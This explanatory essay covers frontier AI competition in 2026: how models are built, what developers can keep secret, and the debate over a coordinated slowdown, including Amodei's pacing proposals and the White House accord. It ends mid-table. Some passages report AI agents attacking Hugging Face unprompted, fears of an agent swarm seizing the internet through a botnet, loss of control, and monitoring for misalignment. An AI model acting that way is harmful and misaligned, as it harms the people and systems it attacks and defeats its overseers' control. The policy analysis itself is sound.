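# Competition among frontier AI developers, the spread of their methods, and whether a coordinated slowdown could hold

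## How a frontier model is built and what could be kept secret

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Only a handful exist, and they build broadly similar systems using broadly similar methods. Some researchers, including senior people at these companies, want them to slow down together while safety work catches up. Whether such an arrangement could hold depends partly on how much of the leader's knowledge its rivals already have or could soon acquire.

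In December 2026 the strongest closed models, which customers can use only through their makers, come from Anthropic (the Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 series), OpenAI (the GPT-6 series) and Google (Gemini 4). Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, come mostly from China. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) described this split in July. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the leading open-weight model. In October it overtook models including DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Meta's Muse Wonder (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Amazon, an American company, also publishes the weights of Ergo.

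### From text to a working model

A language model works on numbers, so software first cuts text into tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word or a syllable, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. The list for DeepSeek's V4 models has about 128,000 entries, according to DeepSeek-AI's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

The tokens then pass through a transformer, a neural network built as a stack of similar layers. Each token enters as a long row of numbers. In every layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward step reworks each token's row separately. After the last layer, the network gives every entry in the token list a probability of coming next. The parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine what each step does. The architecture is the set of layers and how they connect. Many large models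 now use a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which the feed-forward step consists of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few. According to the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026), the router in Moonshot's K3 sends each token through 16 of 896 experts, so each token uses 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters.

Training starts from random parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token at each point in a vast body of text, and after each batch the training program nudges the parameters so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model still predicts text held out of its training:

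L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in the held-out text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th one before seeing it. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, which puts the same quantity on another scale. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in twenty would have a loss of about 3.0 and a perplexity of 20, the same as if it were guessing at random among twenty tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 on a standard collection of English text, down from the previous record of 35.8.

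Loss falls predictably as compute rises. Compute is the number of operations (FLOP) used to train or run a model, and the word is also used for the chips that perform them. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining compute at six operations per active parameter per token. By that rule, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, took about 10²⁵, some thirty times as many. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L is loss and C is compute, to small models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls towards a floor c as compute rises. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss accurately.

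A model fresh from pretraining is good at continuing text and not much else. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) describes the second stage, reinforcement learning, as rewarding the model for good answers or completed tasks, and teaching it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. In rough outline, DeepSeek's method has the model attempt the same task several times. A program scores each attempt, for instance by running the code against tests, and training then makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. For tasks without a checkable answer, DeepSeek has the model grade attempts against a written rubric, and also trains it to grade well.

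This stage can add substantially to a model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Moonshot took the same route from K3 to K3.1 Pro between July and October 2026. The two models have the same base, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the main difference is much more reinforcement learning, run across hundreds of task domains.

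Finally, the developer serves the model, which means running it on its own machines and selling the output by the token. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges $10 per million tokens of K3.1 Pro's output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Reducing the cost of serving is its own branch of engineering. On inputs of a million tokens, DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that its predecessor needed, and a tenth of the working memory for past tokens. Serving also leaves a gap in any secrecy policy, since a rival can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them. Researchers use the term distillation for training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

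### Six things to hide

Architecture is the hardest part to keep secret. A developer that publishes a model's weights also reveals its architecture, because nobody can run the weights without it. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), written by outside engineers, describes K3's expert layer down to the constants. The router scores all 896 experts, a projection halves each token's row from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before it reaches the chosen experts, and two further experts process every token at full width. A closed developer can choose not to publish its architecture, but someone could explain the essentials in a short conversation, and a competent rival can build from a description, though it would still have to do the training.

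The training recipe is everything besides architecture that decides how a model is trained: the data mix, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), the settings and the order of stages. It leaves few traces in the finished model, so it is easier to hide than the architecture. Without a leak, a rival has to rediscover it by experiment, and the most useful parts may only show up at full size. DeepSeek's engineers ran into sudden jumps in loss while training V4 and found two fixes. One sends tokens to experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters, and the other caps extreme values inside the network. The engineers wrote that they did not fully understand why either fix worked, but they published both, which spares rivals an expensive search.

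The raw material for training data is mostly public, and the value lies in the selection. For GPT-3, OpenAI took 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that anyone can download for free, and kept 570 gigabytes. A developer can easily withhold its filters, its licensed additions and the proportions in which it mixes sources, and a rival then has to rebuild them by trial and error.

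The tasks for reinforcement learning are probably easier still to hide, since neither the model's weights nor its answers contain a list of them. They are also laborious to copy, because each needs a problem, an environment to work in and a reliable way of scoring the result. Moonshot ran K3's training inside 51 million small virtual machines, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, and released the software that manages them, but anyone who uses that software still has to write the tasks.

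Infrastructure code spreads work over thousands of chips and keeps a run alive when some of them fail. A company can easily keep this code secret, and writing it from scratch takes scarce engineers. But more of it is becoming public. Moonshot AI published its sandbox software and the routines its K3 model uses for attention and for communication between experts. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model of 744 billion parameters, with just 64 chips, half of them generating attempts and half training. Models have also begun to write such code. Moonshot stated in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising low-level chip code late in the project. If that becomes normal, keeping infrastructure code secret will protect a lead less than it once did.

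The trained weights are the easiest part to copy and the most damaging to lose. At roughly four bits per parameter, K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy can use the model without paying for the original training, and can train it further. But the weights don't show how the developer produced them, so they give a thief little help in building the next model. For a closed developer, keeping the weights secret is a matter of computer security, whereas most of the recipe is in people's heads.

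### From publication to secrecy

In 2020 OpenAI published most of what a competitor would have wanted to know about GPT-3. Brown and colleagues printed a table of eight model sizes with the layers, widths, batch sizes and learning rates (how much each training step changes the parameters) of each. They named the chips and listed five data sources with the share of each in the training mix. They also reported how many times training went through each source, which was 3.4 times for Wikipedia and less than half a time for the filtered web pages. But the paper
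describes two of the sources only as "internet-based books corpora", and OpenAI did not release the weights or the training code.

Three years later, OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* confirms that the model is a transformer trained on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI declined to give further details of its architecture, size, hardware, compute, data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. OpenAI did publish the curve it used to forecast GPT-4's loss, but scaled the axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1, which hid the actual amount. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticized the report for omitting almost all the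 necessary detail, and used published scaling rules to estimate that the model has perhaps 1.1 trillion parameters.

DeepSeek's report on V4 restores nearly everything that OpenAI dropped, and adds the weights.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | withheld | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active |
| Layers | 96 | withheld | 61 |
| Training text | 300 billion tokens | withheld | 33 trillion tokens |
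| Data mix | five sources with shares | "public" and "licensed" | kinds of text, no shares |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00006 | withheld | 0.0002 |
| Reinforcement learning | none | human feedback, no details | algorithm and task domains |
| Weights | kept | kept | published |

The data row shows the opposite pattern from the other rows. DeepSeek's report on its 2026 open-weight flagship is vaguer about the training text than OpenAI was in 2020. It mentions mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, but gives no proportions. People can run, modify and inspect a model that is "open" in the current sense, but they could not rebuild it from its report.

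Closed developers have recently released a different kind of information. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Anthropic responded in December with its own curve, and Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that companies rarely share such data. The curves show rivals how fast OpenAI and Anthropic are improving but reveal very little about their methods.

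### Lag and catch-up time

Part of that improvement is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods or data that give the same capability for less compute. Moonshot puts the gain from K2 to K3 at a factor of about 2.5, so K3's methods should need roughly two-fifths of the compute that K2's did to reach the same capability. Diffusion is the spread of know-how and capability from leading developers to others. (The image-generation technique of the same name is unrelated.) When a method diffuses, the follower gets the compute saving without doing the research.

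People often confuse two measures of how far a follower is behind the leader. Lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. For example, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, on which the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose the leader is at 170 and a follower is at 163. The leader passed 163 half a year ago, so the lag is six months. The catch-up time depends on the follower's own speed. At 14 points a year, it is also six months. If the follower had relied on the leader's papers and outputs, and slows to 7 points a year without new ones, it is a year. If the follower gets more chips and staff and doubles its pace to 28 points a year, it is three months.

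Published figures nearly always measure how far a model lags behind the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models in early December, but this does not show how long Moonshot would need to catch up if those models stopped improving. That catch-up time is what matters for pacing (deliberately advancing capabilities more slowly than a developer could), but nobody can observe it while the leader keeps improving.

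If one developer holds back, how soon another reaches the same point also depends on the route the follower takes. The newsletter Interconnects described K3 as the work of a company executing well on areas everyone knew about, with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic. A follower of that kind needs chips, engineers and time more than secrets. One that relies on distillation, hired staff or stolen weights needs the leader to have gone first.

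## The view that know-how spreads too fast for a slowdown to hold

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on frontier developers to slow down together. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, listed three steps in the plan: outside evaluators inside the companies, common limits for companies in democratic countries and, if possible, a global arrangement. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed the same day. Many opponents replied that if the leaders held back, somebody else would pass them. The strongest form of that reply has four premises and a conclusion:

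1. The basic designs of frontier models are public, so any well-funded developer can build something similar.
2. The followers are only months behind the leaders.
3. No authority can bind all of them, and some publish their weights, which nobody can recall.
4. Followers outside an agreement would keep improving at roughly their present speed.
5. So a slowdown by the leaders would delay dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, and would mainly change who reaches them first.

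Opponents rarely state the fourth premise, but their conclusion depends on it. If a follower keeps up the leader's old pace, it reaches each level of capability later than the leader would have, by the length of its original lag. Whether the leader stops completely or continues at half speed, the follower eventually overtakes it, and the frontier is delayed only by that lag.

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, which is also Chinese, was about three months behind. On those figures, a slowdown that left China out would gain the world only roughly three to nine months.

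### Who opposes a slowdown, and why

Trump answered Amodei the next day. He told reporters that the United States leads China and that he wants to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said some guardrails were possible, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also suggested winning would itself help with the risks. His language soon got harsher. CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) covers his attack on the campaign, and CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, came closer to the argument above when he rejected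 a moratorium because "China will overlap us".

Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, has emphasised the argument more than anyone else in Trump's circle. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, he wrote that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) gave two facts in his favour. K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), at roughly 40% lower cost, and American regulators have no direct control over what a Chinese company publishes.

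In his September reply to Amodei and Altman, however, he told them to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But he opposed their request for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", and for an approval process that would override product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

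This is hard to reconcile with what Sacks wrote in July. If a Chinese model was already near the frontier, two American companies could not prevent superintelligence by agreeing not to build it. Perhaps the best reading is that he objects to legal limits, not to restraint itself. A company can abandon a voluntary slowdown as soon as a rival gets close, whereas a law would bind every American developer until Congress changed it.

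The industry's sceptics mostly argue instead that competition and the threat of lawsuits already make companies careful, so a joint slowdown is unnecessary even if it would hold. This argument doesn't depend on how quickly followers catch up. Huamani (2026) collected the main executives' positions in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that each company has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, and faces significant liability if it doesn't. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that market forces were already at work and "we don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations". He has also said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

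Both also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to compete, and Meta's models trail the leaders', so a common speed limit could make it harder for Meta to catch up. Satya Nadella of Microsoft took a middle position. He welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want "a handful of entities" to control it.

Investors who defend open models also warn that restricting them would hurt American developers. On a podcast in July, Sacks said that treating Chinese open-weight models as stolen property would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem". He cited Thinking Machines and Cursor, two American companies that had built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (ChinaTechNews.com, *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), published two years before the calls for a slowdown, the venture capitalists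 Andreessen and Horowitz called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Their firm invests in start-ups, so rules that raise the cost of building AI could reduce its returns.

The commentator Elliot Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Amodei's proposal would stifle American open-weight models just as Chinese ones spread through the developing world. Amodei wants every new model to have an owner who can withdraw it, and nobody can withdraw published weights. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model family, three billion times in six months. If Leavy is right, the United States could lose its influence over the models everyone else builds on with a slowdown, even if its closed models stayed ahead.

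Opponents make the charge of self-interest too. Sacks accuses AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, or rules that protect established firms from competitors, and told Amodei and Altman that they wanted to slow down partly because they feared product-liability claims. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) had asked whether either side was being hypocritical, since Sacks came from Silicon Valley money and Anthropic was raising billions to build a technology it said it feared. In August, Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's answer that the effect of regulation "really depends" on its content, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down. These accusations don't settle whether followers catch up quickly, but they are a reason to check claims about speed against other evidence.

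### Is the danger overstated, or only hard to stop?

The opponents disagree about the danger itself. Trump said that the people raising alarms were "bringing up things that won't happen". Someone who believes this doesn't much need the argument that know-how spreads too fast, because they would consider a slowdown a waste of time even if every developer in the world joined it. Evidence about what the models do might change that person's mind, but evidence about how fast followers catch up shouldn't.

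Other people could accept the danger and still reject a slowdown. Suppose a new model can find exploitable flaws in the software that hospitals use. Its developer can train it to refuse such requests and can watch for misuse. But if a trailing developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model six months later, attackers can run that model on their own machines and train the refusals away. Restraint at the frontier would only have delayed the attacks. If the hospitals have repaired their software by then, attackers would gain much less from any such model.

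On this view, effort should go into defence and resilience: finding and fixing software flaws, watching for outbreaks of disease, and keeping essential services running after an attack. The lag before the strongest models' skills become freely available is the time defenders have to prepare. They would need early access to those models and a reasonable idea of how long the lag will last. Software repairs remain useful even if an important developer leaves an agreement, whereas the agreement itself would lose most of its value.

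Sacks leans towards this position when he recommends "addressing risks in a targeted way", though he stresses product liability, which gives a company a reason to test what it sells. The European Union is moving the same way and will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, as Constantin notes. But liability works best against a company that sells a service and has assets to lose. It is much weaker against an anonymous attacker using weights downloaded from a foreign developer, the case that worries people who think diffusion is fast.

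Resilience also has limits. Engineers can repair some software within weeks, but stockpiling vaccines or improving ventilation in public buildings takes years, far longer than the lag. Resilience also protects more against misuse than against loss of control. Amodei warned of both, and a model that escaped its developer's control could do harm before any follower had copied it.

A slowdown would also give defenders more time, so it is compatible in principle with building resilience. The best reply is that governments have limited money and attention, and spending years negotiating an agreement that then fails would leave the defences unbuilt.

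### Does the conclusion follow?

Premise 3 was broadly accurate in September 2026. Within days of Amodei's essay, Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China, Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Congress was divided and inactive, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought that major legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident.

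Antitrust law was another obstacle. Amodei had asked Washington for a waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety (Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026)). By 21 September plaintiffs had sued, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had illegally agreed to slow down, potentially harming paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

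But most of these obstacles are political choices. The United States could bind Meta, Amazon and its other domestic followers to a slowdown, and Trump and Johnson are among the people who would decide. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to build the means to control the pace of development. The sceptics' best answer is that even a willing US government could not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. The Chinese government would have to cooperate, and it has reason to distrust a slowdown proposed by the country that is ahead.

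Premise 1 supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Even DeepSeek's detailed report on V4 is not enough to rebuild the model. Thinking Machines and Cursor avoided much of the work of building a model by starting from Moonshot's published K2.5 weights, but this brought them to Moonshot's level, not to the frontier. A sceptic can reply that followers arrive within months, whatever the explanation. That is a fair reply while conditions stay the same, but a slowdown would change them.

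If the leaders stopped, followers that rely on their papers and outputs would probably slow down too, and would need more time to catch up than their current lag. Sceptics can reasonably reply that the leaders are not offering to stop. Altman said that progress would remain rapid and should only be "slower than it otherwise could be". If the leaders keep releasing better models, followers will still have something to copy. A developer like Moonshot, which built K3 largely on familiar ideas, may not need much help from the leaders.

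Even if the followers kept their speed, a few months might still be useful. Sacks said that "every month counts" when arguing against an approval process. If a month matters that much to national power, it could also matter to a team that needs time to understand a dangerous behaviour it has found. Six months just before a dangerous capability appears would probably be far more useful than six months a year earlier. Sceptics reply that a leader can use its lead only once, so a careful developer that slows down now may find itself level with a careless one later, when the stakes are higher. This is a serious objection to slowing down too early, but it also implies that the lead is worth using at some point.

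Trump's version of the argument also contains a tension, because if know-how spreads within months, others will soon catch up with the winner, and it is unclear what winning means. His claim makes more sense if a small lead can suddenly become a large one, for instance because AI systems start to improve themselves faster than people can copy the results. But many advocates of a slowdown expect the greatest danger at that point. Amodei's second essay on pacing proposes a speed limit to keep this process from running unchecked, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A sceptic who expects such a jump has a strong reason to want to be first, but can no longer easily dismiss the advocates' warnings.

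For people who accept the danger, the case against a slowdown therefore depends on four factual claims:

- Followers could reach the leaders' present level within months, even with fewer new models and papers to learn from.
- They have, or could soon get, enough chips, data and skilled staff to continue past that level on their own.
- No feasible agreement or control could hold back the followers that matter most, above all the Chinese developers.
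- The few months that a slowdown would gain are worth less for safety than the lead that the more careful developers would give up.

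## The view that the leading companies can slow down together

People who want a joint slowdown mostly accept that other developers are close behind the leading companies. They think the leading companies could still use a lead of some months to make their systems safer, if they slow down together and stop helping the others catch up.

### The employees' statement

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

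The list had 1,171 names on 29 July; the figure of 1,134 presumably comes from an earlier day. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, also signed, two months before Zuckerberg publicly opposed an industry-wide slowdown.

In a comment on the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would provide much-needed time, "but no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If every company would rather slow down together than race, but would rather race than slow down alone, they will all race. An agreement can help, provided each company can see that the others are keeping to it.

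Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting new models with few public rules. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. So the US government can already hold back a domestic model's release. Slowing what companies train and use internally is harder, and nobody had built the tools for it.

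### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) proposed pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would continue training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

His first step is for every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Without them, a company could promise to slow down and carry on in private. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

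Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf objected that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. That was a fair criticism of the September plan, because an evaluator who finds a broken promise can report it and embarrass the company but can't stop a training run.

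The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei conceded that parts of this are legally difficult and need government support. The main difficulty is antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and American courts usually condemn a plain agreement to restrict output without asking whether it did any good. A promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to improve their products more slowly could look like such an agreement. Safety is not a dependable defence, because in 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that price competition would endanger the public. The Justice Department can say it won't prosecute, but private plaintiffs can still sue, as some did within days of the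 essay.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's wish for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without one. They may well be right about talks, since competitors in many industries write technical safety standards together, and the law permits that much more readily than a common limit on output. But Amodei's second step differs from ordinary cooperation on safety because it includes a common limit on speed. Companies could avoid the legal problem if Congress set the limit, because they would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

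The third step is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, even though compliance is hard to verify. The White House made a small start in September, when it took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can help in an emergency, but it doesn't commit either country to slowing down.

### Why now and not in 2023

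In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

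A sceptic could object that this reasoning would always favour waiting, since next year's models will teach researchers even more. Amodei replies that the danger is growing too. He says he changed his mind for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

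Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, reports that as recently as January 2026 Amodei considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Both of his reasons for changing his mind concern how dangerous AI has become, and neither makes China more likely to cooperate. The plan therefore relies on the lead over China to answer his January objection.

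### Five principles for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed federal legislation. He still regards stopping or pausing AI as both infeasible and undesirable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises his five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies must assess the risks each time a frontier model starts training or goes into internal use, as well as at release, and must disclose serious incidents.
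2. The government or licensed third parties must test the models, and can block both releases and internal training.
3. Embedded evaluators must have employee-like access inside the companies.
4. Companies must wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

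The second principle largely answers Karpf's point about penalties. Amodei also wants to keep existing liability, so a company that complied with the new law could still be sued for harm it carelessly caused. He would let states pass stricter rules in most areas, as Mowshowitz notes with approval. This weakens Sacks's charge that the companies want regulation as a shield against lawsuits, at least for Anthropic.

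Under the fourth and most novel principle, Amodei proposes a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Today, if a company finishes a much stronger model on 1 March, its researchers can immediately use it to develop its successor. With a 90-day wait, they would have to keep using the older model until 30 May.

Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days, during which staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this hopelessly inadequate (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI from improving itself, so the waits would total 84 days.

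The same calculation with waits of 60 to 90 days gives a total of 360 to 540 days, or roughly a year to a year and a half. That would be close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for, but it is an upper limit. Researchers would keep working with the older model during each wait, so the next generation would be delayed by less than the full wait. If the older model is nearly as good at research as the new one, the delay might be small.

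Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei thinks a company that loses the lead still influences how the others behave, but less than the leader does. If so, adopting a long wait alone could reduce Anthropic's influence, whereas a law could make every company wait several times as long as 14 days.

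Anthropic did take other steps that slow its work. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic could reverse them.

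### What the rivals and the White House accepted

On 12 September, within hours of the first essay, Altman, Musk, Nadella and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, while Huang dissented. Public agreement among so many competitors was remarkable, but it committed them to little. Altman, for example, wanted somewhat slower progress but gave no rate that an outsider could check.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can be trusted to restrain itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down. Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Altman, by contrast, said later that month that OpenAI would put off its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though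 the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

A common speed limit would suit whoever is ahead, because it makes overtaking harder. But OpenAI and Musk's company also supported the idea, though they had less to gain from preserving the current order. Anthropic's six-week delay is also a real sacrifice, because by Amodei's account American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have minded, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. None of this reveals anyone's motives. Karpf's stronger point is that even sincere companies should not write their own limits, and Amodei's turn from a voluntary plan to legislation partly addresses it.

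The government's response was much weaker than Amodei's plan. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI) with six companies. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk and Huang (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Neither Amazon nor any Chinese developer signed.

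The companies promised four layers of control. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again, and an independent board committee will oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and left open the possibility of Congress later turning the measures into law.

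The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company now has until 31 December to set up its internal team and hire its outside auditor (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also reports a January date for board reviews. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that misses these dates faces no penalty.

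The outside auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluator but has a narrower job, which is to assess whether a company's controls operate as intended. The accord does not promise the auditor employee-like access. Most importantly, it does not limit speed, so a company could satisfy all four layers while improving its models as fast as its chips allow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

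Any real limit on the pace of AI development will therefore probably have to come from Congress. Parekh notes in a second instalment that Democrats take control of both houses in January. That improves the chances of a bill, though Trump could still veto it.

### Spending a lead

Amodei says that the United States would stay ahead in a coordinated slowdown. American developers would move more slowly, but China would remain behind because it would have fewer chips and less to copy. The leaders would give up part of their lead to be more cautious, while limiting what the followers gain. Whether this can work depends on how much the followers slow down too.

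A simple model makes the dependence clear. Suppose that the leaders are L months ahead, measured at their old pace. They slow to a fraction r of that pace, and the followers move at a fraction f of it. If f is larger than r, the followers draw level after L / (f − r) months. By then, the slowdown has delayed the frontier by

D = L × (1 − r) / (f − r)

months compared with the old pace. In the sceptics' case f is 1, so the delay equals L. It grows quickly once the followers slow down. The table shows D when the leaders move at half their old pace:

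| Followers' pace | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the leaders' old pace | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
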